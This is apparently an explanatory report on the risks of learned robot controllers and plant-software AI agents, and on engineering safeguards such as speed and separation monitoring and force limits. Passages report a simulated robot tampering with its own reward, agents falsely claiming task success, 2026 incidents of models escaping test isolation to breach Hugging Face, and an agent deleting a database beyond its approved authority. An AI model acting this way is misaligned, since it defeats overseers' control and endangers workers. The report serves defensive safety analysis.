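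*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey of such omissions, tested 24 vision-language-action policies in simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks. It checked each run against safety limits, such as those on contact force, tilting a held object and knocking other objects aside. Fifteen policies each succeeded in more than 90% of their tabletop runs but broke at least one limit in 18–28% of runs. In the kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful runs broke at least one limit. Among five policies tested on kitchen tasks under the same conditions, the success rate ranged from 43.1% to 81.9%, but the share of runs within the limits stayed close to 50%.

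These breaches occurred in simulated scenes with no people present, so they are not injuries. Moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm counted as a violation, and the simulator's contact forces are partly artefacts. In one kitchen task, every successful run by every policy broke a limit, which suggests a problem with the task or the threshold. The result still shows that a success rate is a poor guide to how a robot reaches its goal. When Fan and colleagues used their safety labels for further training, one policy's share of safe runs rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while its success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%.

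### Drift under online learning

During online learning, an update that corrects one error can also change the controller's response to other inputs. Adelard considers these side effects infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models. To assure a continuously learning system, engineers would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard thinks is probably infeasible in most cases.

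A chance event can lead a learned controller to act outside its intended scope. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated robot that could tamper with its own reward by staying in a particular region, as if holding down a button. Random movement was very unlikely to reveal this. But once a target happened to fall inside the region, a standard learning algorithm consistently discovered the trick, and the robot's good behaviour until then had given no sign that it would.

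Suppose a polishing robot's reward rises with the quality measured by a sensor, and a loose cable makes that sensor read too high whenever the arm is stretched out. If the robot reaches that posture once, later updates can make it more common, and the arm may end up moving through space that the original assessment treated as empty. The signs would be a gradual change in paths, contact forces or protective stops without any new product or planned software release. Replaying a fixed set of recorded inputs through each new version of the controller could reveal the change earlier.

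A controller that learns on real equipment also acts on its surroundings before its training is finished. On one connector task, Wang and colleagues' method produced a median peak sideways force of 2.4 newtons late in training, compared with 8.5 and 9.1 newtons for two other learning methods. Those figures include failed and human-assisted attempts. The other methods also lacked the force-responsive control layer that Wang and colleagues added, so the reward alone does not explain the gap.

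No published study seems to have measured how often drift occurs on a working production line. Some developers have avoided drift for other reasons. The Neuromeka team, for example, tried online reinforcement learning for moving the soldering iron into place but replaced it because the policy often settled on suboptimal solutions.

A frozen model does not change, but its inputs can drift away from the training data, for example if a supplier changes the colour of a part. Replacing the model with a retrained version can also cause unexpected changes, but these happen all at once and at a known time, when engineers can test for them.

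### A wrong judgement that a step has succeeded

A model that controls a robot through a task with several steps must decide when each step is finished. It may judge this from camera images or from the position of the robot's joints, and either can mislead it. *ReViP* (2026) uses the term "false completion" for cases where a model proceeds or stops although the goal is unmet. In an example from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot fails to grasp a bowl and then moves its empty gripper to the plate as if it were holding the bowl.

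The consequences depend on the next step. An empty gripper above a plate is harmless, but a cutter that starts on an unsecured workpiece can throw it across the cell. This error can also occur without online learning. It usually shows up when the controller's log records a success that does not match a separate measurement, such as weight, torque or a later inspection. The Neuromeka cell uses a load cell (a force sensor) to detect when a cable is stuck, and the robot then pulls the cable back and tries again.

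Even capable general-purpose models can misjudge when a task is finished. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that a vision-language model controlling a robot completed 737 of 800 benchmark episodes. In 25 of the 63 failures, it declared the task complete too early. In one of these, it had pushed a cube onto its target but was still holding the tool it should have released.

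*CodeActionBench* (2026) tested AI agents that control a robot by writing code, with 75 attempts for each of three configurations. The agents wrongly claimed success in 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Together with the correct claims, this means about one success report in 19 was false for the first configuration and more than one in four for each of the others. A production system that releases the next machine based on such a report would need an independent check.

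A robot can also learn the wrong behaviour if the same mistaken judgement supplies its reward. Robometer's published training method ends an attempt once the reward model classifies it as successful. When Luo and colleagues applied that test to drawer-opening attempts, it accepted 89% of the failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer, but only 73% of the real successes. Policies trained with this method opened the wrong drawer more often.

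### An instruction misread by a vision-language-action model

The scene often affects what a vision-language-action model does more than the words of its instruction do. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) found that leading models largely ignored their instructions despite success rates above 95% on standard benchmarks. Some of those benchmarks assign only one task to each arrangement of objects, so a model can score well by recognising the arrangement. A factory station that has made the same product for months may produce training data with the same weakness.

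Several simulation studies show that a learned controller can ignore its instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) told models to pick up a different object from the same table, and in nearly all runs the robot went for the original one. When asked for butter, for instance, it took the alphabet soup. *LIBERO-PRO* replaced the instruction with meaningless letters, and the model made almost the same movement as before.

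The words of an instruction can still influence what a model does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) found that two leading models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to changes in directional words, but much less to rephrasing or to the name of an absent object. Extra training can also help. Hou and Zhao raised a model's success on new instructions from 0% to 90% by training it on a single added task, but only to 28% by training it on several.

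Instructions about how to carry out a task seem to be even less reliable. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) reports that telling a robot mid-task where to grasp an object or which path to take generally did not make it more successful, and that frequent interventions made it substantially less successful. An instruction such as "keep away from the aisle" therefore cannot replace a physical or programmed limit.

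On a factory floor, a controller that misreads an instruction would typically make a well-executed movement with the wrong part. The log could be misleading because it would contain the correct instruction. A model can make this error whether it is frozen or still learning.

A robot may also follow an instruction correctly when it should refuse. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the π0 model on safe household tasks, then gave it hazardous instructions, such as mixing cleaning products, that called for similar movements. They tested each instruction 100 times on a physical Franka Panda arm, using harmless substitutes for dangerous materials. The robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. After training that included examples of refusal, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the hazardous ones.

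Low completion rates can hide how far a robot got with a task. In the simulated version of the experiment, π0 completed 33% of the hazardous tasks but came close in 61%, so clumsiness prevented many of the bad outcomes. Refusal training also worked less well when the safe and hazardous instructions were nearly identical. A factory robot could face this problem with two drums of the same shape, only one of which is safe to pour into a particular tank.

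### How close are these experiments to factory work?

The experiments closest to factory work are the cabinet assembly, the Neuromeka cell and the connector trials on the Flexiv arm, but they mostly measured success and contact force rather than danger to people. The drawer and hazardous-instruction experiments used real Franka arms in laboratories, while *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO* tested ignored or meaningless instructions in simulation. Fan and colleagues supplemented their simulations with a hardware pilot on a small SO-101 arm, where 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

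These percentages are not accident rates for factories. A robot that opens the right drawer in fewer than one in five attempts is not ready for a production line, and a better policy might make fewer mistakes of every kind. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a result of "no collision observed" applies only to the system version, scenarios and amount of exposure in the test. Much of the literature reviewed in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) concerns deliberate attacks, whose success rates do not measure how often harm occurs without an attacker.

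The experiments are better evidence that the mechanisms exist than of how common they are. The drawer study is the most persuasive evidence that they exist because it changed only the reward, repeated the training several times and found the same pattern on a physical robot.

### Does a narrow action space keep errors small?

Many industrial engineers would reply that their learned controllers have few ways to go wrong. The ENEOS model, for example, adjusts two valves within set limits, and it cannot decide to do anything else. This is a good argument for much light assembly work. (An AI agent in plant software can have a far wider choice of actions.)

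Designers can narrow a controller's choices in several ways. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a Doosan M0609 arm that solves a block puzzle. The software rules out illegal moves in advance, keeps the gripper within a space of 1 by 1 by 0.8 metres and stops the arm if the external force exceeds 5 newtons. In the connector trials, each step moved the Flexiv arm by no more than 5 mm along any axis. Even the worst-performing method had an average peak force of about 13 newtons in its successful trials, roughly the weight of 1.3 kilograms.

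Force limits can also hold while a robot is still learning. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a paper on industrial connector assembly, describes a limit that allows large commands in free space and tightens on contact. In 20 trials, the experimenters commanded 20 newtons of force against a rigid stop, and the measured force settled at the limit. With limits like this, a bad decision will usually waste only a connector and a few seconds.

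The argument is weaker when the dangerous choice is within the bounds. Opening the wrong drawer takes no more speed or force than opening the right one, and both routes in the two-route example could satisfy the same limits on the robot's movement. A narrow action space limits the size of each movement, but the controller can still choose the wrong object or make a risky movement repeatedly.

The size of a controller's action space is also a poor guide to how much harm one permitted movement can do. The robot that killed an operator in 1984 had the narrowest action space possible, since it could only repeat a fixed program. A learned controller for a press or a heavy arm could cause the same injury by making a normal movement while someone is in the way.

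A limit on force does not limit heat, so a soldering iron can burn a hand with a touch far too light to trigger a 5-newton stop. Blades and needles can also injure at low force. The limits that make a robot safe with a plastic connector may therefore be inadequate when someone fits another tool, even if the software stays the same.

In a hazardous process, a series of small errors can slowly overfill a vessel or raise its pressure, even if each valve adjustment is within its limits. The ENEOS column contains butadiene, a flammable gas, so restricting the controller to two valves would not make the process safe without the plant's separate alarms and interlocks.

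## Can an AI agent in plant software exceed its authority?

An AI agent can exceed its authority, and in 2026 several did, though none of the cases described below happened in a factory. An agent's authority is the set of actions that the people responsible for it have approved, which is often narrower than what its login allows. For example, a planning agent's account may allow it to cancel any maintenance order, while its managers expect it only to move orders by a day or two. The agent can then exceed its authority without bypassing any security controls. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on which systems the agent can change and what protects people from those systems.

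### What agents do in a plant

Many of the jobs that companies might give an agent in a plant are office work with physical consequences. An agent can read a pump's vibration data and write a maintenance order, or rearrange the day's production when a delivery is late. It can draft code for a programmable logic controller. In the most direct arrangement, it changes set points, the target values for variables such as temperature or speed that ordinary controllers maintain.

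According to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, language models typically work in the business network, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while smaller predictive models run closer to the machines. An agent that writes set points departs from this layout. The publishing agencies expect vendors to sell more devices with AI for engineering and modifying control, so such departures may become common.

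### From a software action to an injury

A set point can be dangerous even within the normal range. Suppose an agent raises a curing oven from 180 to 200 °C to make up for lost time. The oven's controller holds the new temperature accurately, and that temperature is safe for the usual coating. But the next batch contains more solvent, and at 200 °C flammable vapour builds up faster than the fan removes it. Checking only the temperature would not prevent this change.

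An agent might endanger maintenance workers by restarting a line too early. It might treat a repair as finished because someone has ticked the last item on the work order, and release the line while a fitter is still inside. Agents that control robots by writing code have reported success after failing a task, so an agent's own report does not prove that the line is clear. A padlock on the power switch would prevent the restart if the fitter had put one on. Most of the US robot deaths that Layne counted happened during maintenance.

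The effect of a cancelled inspection is slower and easier to calculate. A safety device that fails silently stays broken until someone tests it. For a single device, engineers commonly approximate the chance that it is broken when needed as

P ≈ λT / 2

where λ is the rate of hidden failures and T is the time between inspections. If an oven's over-temperature cut-out fails silently once in 50 years on average, a yearly inspection gives P = 1%. If an agent keeps postponing the inspection and the gap grows to three years, P rises to 3%. Suppose a company has 100 such ovens and each overheats once in five years. The cut-out would then fail to act about once every 20 months instead of once every five years. Until the first failure, the company would see only less downtime.

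Altering an interlock can immediately remove the protection it provides. Suppose a controller's program runs a conveyor only while a gate is shut, and a loose gate switch keeps stopping production. An agent asked to reduce these stops could add a two-second delay before the conveyor halts. Production improves, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time and may reach the rollers while they are still turning. If the gate switch also feeds an independent safety controller that the agent cannot edit, the conveyor still stops at once.

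A tired engineer could make any of these mistakes, but an agent can make many more changes in a day and can repeat the same mistake on every similar machine before anyone has looked at the first.

### Four levels of access

The main way to limit such mistakes is to restrict what the agent can change. The levels below run from least to most direct.

| Access | What the agent can do | Example | What can still go wrong |
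|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read data and report on it | Summarises the night's alarms | The summary omits an important alarm |
| Advisory | Recommend a change that a person then makes | Suggests a valve position for an operator to enter | The operator stops checking the suggestions |
| Approval required | Prepare a change that takes effect once a person agrees | Drafts controller code and installs it after sign-off | The approver misses one bad line |
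| Direct write | Make a change without asking | Adjusts an oven's temperature | The change takes effect before anyone has seen it |

The ENEOS controller, which is not a language-model agent, moved from advisory to direct-write access after six months. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends that agents also gain autonomy gradually, and that they lose some of it after failures.

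An agent can have different levels of access to different systems. It may have read-only access to the machine controllers but direct write access to the maintenance software, which would let it cancel an oven inspection. A plant manager who hears that an agent is "read-only" should ask which systems that covers.

To make an agent read-only, the restriction has to be built into its account or the network, so that a forbidden command fails even if the agent sends it. Instructing the agent not to change anything is not enough, because agents built on language models may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives, the six agencies warn. The agencies also want permission checked again for each action. A restart that was harmless when the line was empty may be dangerous the next day if a fitter is inside.

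People can also use an agent to exceed their own authority. Security specialists call it the "confused deputy" problem when someone uses a program's broader permissions to do what their own don't allow. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. In a factory, a supervisor under pressure might, without any bad intent, ask a scheduling agent to "clear the overdue items" and lose a month of safety inspections.

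Human approval works less well when there is a lot to approve. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes a day, one in 200 is dangerous, and the approver catches 90% of the dangerous ones. One dangerous change would get through every 20 days on average. The approver would probably do better with five important requests a day, but then somebody has to decide which changes need approval. The agencies give that decision to the system's designers or operators and rule out leaving it to the agent. If the agent decided, then whenever it misjudged a dangerous change as harmless, it would also skip the check that could have caught the mistake.

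### Cases from 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in an internal cybersecurity test in July got around the controls isolating them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic, another AI developer, has disclosed that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

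Two smaller cases came from everyday use. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes how an agent at PocketOS, a software supplier to automotive businesses, deleted an entire production database and its backups in May after encountering mismatched credentials during a routine task. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. In August, GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reported that an assistant booking gym classes for a user in Australia had made unapproved changes in the booking system and had also removed another customer from a waiting list, a removal it could not undo.

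These two cases are closer to plant work than the laboratory intrusions are, because both agents were doing ordinary jobs. But the evidence is thin, because the explanation of the PocketOS deletion comes from the chief executive of the affected company, and individual cases cannot show how often agents exceed their authority. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey cited by IT Brew, 65% of enterprises reported at least one agent-related incident, but that figure covers harm such as data exposure and disruption, whatever the cause, so it does not measure how often agents exceed their authority.

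### What carries over to a plant?

The tendency to take an unapproved route to an assigned goal would carry over to plant software. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI said its models had no malicious intent and acted only to solve the test they had been set. The agencies give a more ordinary example, in which an agent responsible for a server's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot. A factory agent judged on machine availability has the same reason to postpone inspections, because they stop production.

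Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, based on OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In a plant, the equivalent warning sign might be a refused command. If an agent tries to write to a controller that it is only allowed to read, the refusal prevents any harm, but the attempt is still a near miss and deserves investigation. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends prioritizing reviews of such blocked actions.

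Other features of the OpenAI case make it a poor guide to how often a plant agent would overstep. The models were working on cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, so looking for weaknesses was close to their assignment, whereas an agent that schedules maintenance does not have that task. The most active model was a highly capable one that OpenAI used only for internal research. The case also involved far more agents than a factory would normally need, about 1,200 according to Greenblatt (2026) in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI also says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails in its commercial products would have detected the incident as unsafe, though this is the company's own assessment.

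Independent evidence about the incident is limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an inquiry conducted at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days by two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their work therefore cannot settle how the company handled the warning signs from weeks earlier.

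An agent in a plant can cause harm that nobody can reverse, such as a crushed hand, whereas a company can restore a deleted database if it has kept a separate backup. But a spring-loaded relief valve opens at its set pressure whatever the software commands, and many machines also have independent safety controllers. In October, however, MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* relayed a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that legacy plant equipment may not support the security controls used in office systems. A plant may therefore find it harder than an office network to stop an agent from reaching a controller, even if it is better at containing what happens next.

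### Tests on industrial equipment

A test by the US consultancy Booz Allen shows that current agents can operate unfamiliar plant systems. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the firm's isolated industrial laboratory. Starting from a breach at the edge of the network, they reached an industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. They adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment within minutes.

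The test seems to have measured what agents can achieve when told to attack. It shows that unfamiliar industrial software is not much of a barrier, but not how often a maintenance agent would enter a control network without permission. Eight successes out of eight is also a small sample, and it comes from a firm that sells cybersecurity services. To measure overstepping, experimenters would need to give an agent an ordinary job, such as reducing downtime on a simulated line, leave an unauthorised shortcut open, and count how often the agent took it and how often it stopped to ask.

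MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to numerous attacks using AI agents by 30 November 2026, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. CISA said that agents make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the underlying techniques. These attacks are misuse by people, so they should not count as evidence that industrial agents exceed their authority. They do give plants another reason to keep an agent's permissions narrow, because an intruder who takes over the agent inherits them.

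### What governments advise

*Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from December 2025, is still the most relevant official advice for factories. The agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. For predictive maintenance, the AI in their example has read-only access to plant data. They also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI, so the AI needs no standing connection into the plant network.

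Several of their recommendations deal with what happens when the AI is wrong:

- Operators set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
- Contracts require AI vendors to disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.
- Operators, not vendors, control whether AI features are on or off.
- Logs record the AI under its own identity, separate from human users and other machines.

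The last of these would help accident investigators, who could otherwise mistake an agent's restart command for an operator's.

One worked example in the principles is less careful. In it, a fictional company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is that the company might replace equipment too early. The opposite error, in which the AI predicts no failure and the company skips a needed repair, is more likely to hurt somebody.

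The guidance from May 2026 is stricter about language-model agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Read literally, this would rule out an agent that changes set points on a hazardous process, even with approval. But the May document concerns agents in office IT and refers readers to the December principles for governing AI in plants, which still allow supervised control. A factory that wants to let an agent propose set points could therefore find support both for and against doing so.

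Some of the May advice also needs adapting for a plant. The agencies suggest that several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and that a person joins them for high-risk ones. Agents built on the same language model may make the same mistakes, so three approvals could provide little more protection than one. A simple program that checks whether a proposed temperature suits the coating in the oven would be a more independent test.

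Governments issued more guidance in October 2026, most of it on general computer security. The NSA's advice of 8 October applies "zero trust" to operational technology. Under this approach, operators assume that an intruder may already be inside and check every user, device and message. The NSA also lists AI in plants as a source of new risks (ExecutiveGov, *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes advice to AI developers on containing models during tests. Days later, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026), CISA, the NSA and the standards institute NIST issued ten practices for preparing for, detecting and recovering from incidents with rogue agents.

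The December principles and both sets of advice on AI models and rogue agents are voluntary. A factory also can't easily prove that an agent will stay within its authority. The six agencies acknowledge that weaknesses in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security, and that agents may behave differently during evaluation. Until methods improve, they advise assuming that an agent may behave unexpectedly and putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

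## How are workers protected from a controller nobody can fully predict?

The main protection is a separate, much simpler system that limits what a machine can do, whatever its controller commands. Factories have used such systems for decades. Engineers need to show that a robot arm will stop before it reaches anyone, or that it is too slow and light to injure a person it touches. They can do this without knowing exactly how a learned controller will move the arm. The cybersecurity agencies similarly advise assuming that AI agents will behave unexpectedly and containing that behaviour.

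### Limits instead of predictions

A policy that works from camera images has far more possible inputs than anyone could test. A basic safety controller might check only three conditions: whether the gate is open, whether the scanner's field is clear and whether the arm is above its speed limit. An engineer can test all eight combinations in an afternoon.

Most of the remaining uncertainty is about hardware, such as a worn relay or a broken wire. Engineers use failure statistics for these parts to calculate a safety function's performance level, a grade from a to e tied to its probability of dangerous failure per hour. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, generally required level d, the second highest, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026).

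The learned controller and the safety controller have to be separate. If both rely on the same camera, one dirty lens can give both bad data. If the software that moves the robot can also edit the safety controller's speed limit, the limit doesn't protect workers from a fault in that software. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 addresses part of this problem. Hartmann and colleagues report that it has detailed rules for safety settings, including checksums (short codes that reveal whether a setting has changed), and newly requires an assessment of cyber threats.

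### Three ways to combine AI with a safety function

TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers three uses of AI. The table adds an example of each.

| Use of AI | Example | What engineers have to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI inside a safety function | A learned model detects people and triggers the stop | Whether the model detects people reliably enough |
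| A conventional safety function guarding AI-controlled equipment | A laser scanner stops an arm that a learned policy moves | The scanner, the stop circuit and the assumed speeds and loads |
| AI as a design tool for safety functions | A language model drafts a safety controller's program | The finished program, with the usual reviews and tests |

Only a conventional guard frees engineers from having to predict what a learned model will do. The ENEOS distillation column has such a guard in its separate alarms and interlocks. When AI has only drafted a safety program, it plays no part once the machine is running, so a mistake in the draft is an ordinary software fault that reviewers can look for. They may, however, read generated code less carefully than they should.

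A conventional guard also makes online learning easier to accept. ISO/IEC warn that continuously improving a model undermines its safety tests, but an arm's stopping distance doesn't depend on which version of a policy is moving it, as long as the speed limit, tool and heaviest load stay the same.

Learning can still change how often the guard has to stop the machine, as it did for the robot that learned to take the aisle route. A rising number of stops is therefore a reason to reassess a machine, even if every stop has worked.

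### Speed and separation monitoring

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a robot far enough from a person, given both their speeds, that it can stop before contact. External observer systems in the robot's cell do the watching, as Marvel and Norcross (2016), in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, describe it. The required distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots and people who share a workspace. If the person walks at a steady speed and the robot brakes evenly, it is

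S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + ½ v_r t_s + C + Z

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* uses a formula of this form. Each term covers a distance that the gap could lose before the robot stands still:

- v_h(t_r + t_s) is how far the person walks at speed v_h. It covers both the reaction time t_r, during which the system detects the person and sends the stop command, and the stopping time t_s, because the person may keep walking while the robot brakes.
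- v_r t_r is how far the robot travels at its full speed v_r before it starts to brake.
- ½ v_r t_s is the braking distance. A robot that slows evenly from v_r to zero has an average speed of half v_r.
- C is how far a hand or arm can get into the monitored field before the sensor detects it.
- Z is an allowance for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop, and C and Z add up to 0.3 metres. The table shows this case and two variations. The faster robot in the table brakes equally hard, so it takes 0.6 seconds to stop.

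| Part of the distance | Original case | 0.2 s more delay | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person walking | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Allowances | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Total | 1.19 m | 1.71 m | 2.22 m |

More than half of the original distance comes from the person's movement. An extra 0.2 seconds of delay adds 0.52 metres, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 metres per second. For an arm that reaches 1 metre in every direction, that delay would enlarge the circle people have to stay out of from about 15 to 23 square metres. A factory short of floor space therefore has a strong reason to buy faster sensors, or to assume a shorter delay than it has measured.

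The formula does not depend on the robot's task or planned path. If the safety controller enforces a limit of 1.0 metre per second, a learned policy can command twice that speed without making the distance of 1.19 metres too short. Stopping time is harder to fix in advance because it can depend on the load and on how far the arm is extended. An engineer can measure it along a programmed robot's path, but a learned controller may move the arm into a different posture or pick up a heavier part, so the calculation must use the longest stopping time that the robot's limits allow.

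One of the allowances, C, depends on the sensor's detection capability, d. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) quote the rule for flat sensing fields, such as those of laser scanners, as C = 8(d − 14), with both lengths in millimetres. If a sensor can detect objects 30 millimetres across, C is 128 millimetres, which would leave 172 millimetres for position errors in the example above.

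In their own experiment, they used cameras and neural networks to locate a worker beside a KUKA arm that was tightening three screws on an engine block. The delay alone increased the required distance by up to about 1.4 metres, which a person walks in nearly 0.9 seconds. Whether a learned detector is reliable enough for a safety function is a separate question.

With the best method, the robot's working cycle was still over 15% shorter than with a laser scanner and up to 35% shorter than when it ran at its lowest speed throughout. It saved time by slowing down only when a person came close, and then to a speed meant to keep any contact within the limits for the human body. The experiment had one participant and one task, with ten repetitions for each method, and Bricher and Müller stress that theirs is not a certified safety system.

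### Power and force limiting

In many jobs a person has to work within a metre of the robot. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the robot slow, light or soft enough that the contact stays within set limits for pain or injury. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the relation between speed and force.

They treat the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v and the body part as a mass m_H at rest. The tissue between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. The spring is most compressed, and the force therefore highest, at the moment when both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). The kinetic energy lost up to that moment is ½μv², where

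μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

is called the reduced mass. All of this energy goes into the spring, which stores F²/2k when the force is F. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk)

The peak force is proportional to the speed, but only to the square root of the reduced mass and of the stiffness. An engineer can halve the force by halving the speed or by cutting the reduced mass to a quarter.

If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a body part with an effective mass of 40 kg, the reduced mass μ is 8 kg. Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*, a reference table from a firm that sells force-measuring equipment, lists a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre for the chest and pelvis. With these values, the peak force is about 112 newtons at 0.25 metres per second and about 447 newtons at 1 metre per second.

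For the chest, ISO/TS 15066 sets limits of 140 newtons for sustained pressure and 280 newtons for a brief impact. The slower robot stays below both, but the faster one exceeds the impact limit by about 60%. The maximum speed within that limit would be about 0.63 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adopted the method and its values unchanged, so these limits are still current.

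The ISO specification's contact limits are based on pain rather than injury. They come largely from a University of Mainz study in which 100 healthy adults reported when slowly increasing pressure became painful at 29 points on the body. For impacts shorter than half a second, the specification allows at least twice as much force, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one. Healthy volunteers may not represent an older worker or someone with an injured wrist. ISO said in 2016 that it expected the values to change in later editions.

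A pinned body part is in more danger than a free one. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 gives a forearm an effective mass of 2 kg, and Inmotion lists the forearm's stiffness as 40,000 newtons per metre. If the same 10 kg robot hits a free forearm at 0.25 metres per second, the formula gives a force of about 65 newtons. If the forearm is resting against a bench and can't move away, its effective mass, m_H, is effectively infinite. The reduced mass, μ, then rises to 10 kg and the force to about 158 newtons. The specification accounts for pinning only by lowering the permitted force, so Zanella and colleagues recommend using the larger reduced mass wherever the robot could trap someone.

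The formula also leaves out the force the motors keep applying after the first impact. The robot that killed an operator in 1984 stalled against his body and kept pressing. A low approach speed would not have prevented this, so designers also have to limit the sustained force or make the arm release the person.

Another source of error is the robot's effective mass. The specification estimates it as the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts, or 10 kg for a 2 kg load and 16 kg of moving parts. The true value depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact. Zanella and colleagues say that the estimate is often too cautious, but that in some postures it is too low, which makes the calculated speed limit too high.

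The force of a collision depends on the robot's posture and speed, and posture is harder to predict with a learned controller than with a programmed one. According to Bricher and Müller, assessors usually determine forces for given postures and speeds before installation, and often apply the lowest permitted speed everywhere. They know which postures a fixed program will produce, but a learned policy can reach the same part with its elbow in a different place, so measurements along one path are of little use for predicting forces along the next. Engineers can either keep the low speed throughout or continuously calculate the robot's effective mass and adjust the speed limit to match. The second option requires accurate data on the robot and its load.

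### Why the robot alone can't be "collaborative"

The permitted force also depends on the tool, because it equals the permitted pressure multiplied by the contact area. If a tool tip has a tenth of the contact area, the permitted force is a tenth as large and so, by the formula above, is the permitted speed. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* quotes Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asking at a 2016 safety conference whether an application would be acceptable if a force-limited robot were handling a knife.

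The body limits apply to whatever touches the person, including the tool and the workpiece, according to DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term "collaborative robot". Hartmann and colleagues explain that "collaborative" can describe only an application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece, program and surrounding machines. A factory that fits a blade to a force-limited arm therefore has to assess the new combination.

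### Filters that correct a command

A protective stop interrupts production, so designers often add software that corrects a bad command before a stop becomes necessary. In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, a presentation on the draft of TR 5469, Egawa and Mariani (2022) describe several ways to do this. A conventional back-up controller can take over when a monitor detects an unsafe condition. A supervisor can restrict the learned controller to a safe set of actions. If neither is possible, several learned models can vote on the output.

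Voting among models is the weakest of these options if the models make the same mistakes. Egawa and Mariani therefore recommend using models that differ, for example in training data, sensors, hardware and development teams. The ENEOS plant has the stronger options, which are a restricted set of actions and a conventional back-up.

A control barrier function is a mathematical way to build a supervisor. It is a quantity h that is positive while the machine is in a safe state and zero at the boundary. The filter passes on the command closest to the one the learned controller chose, among those that satisfy

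dh/dt ≥ −αh

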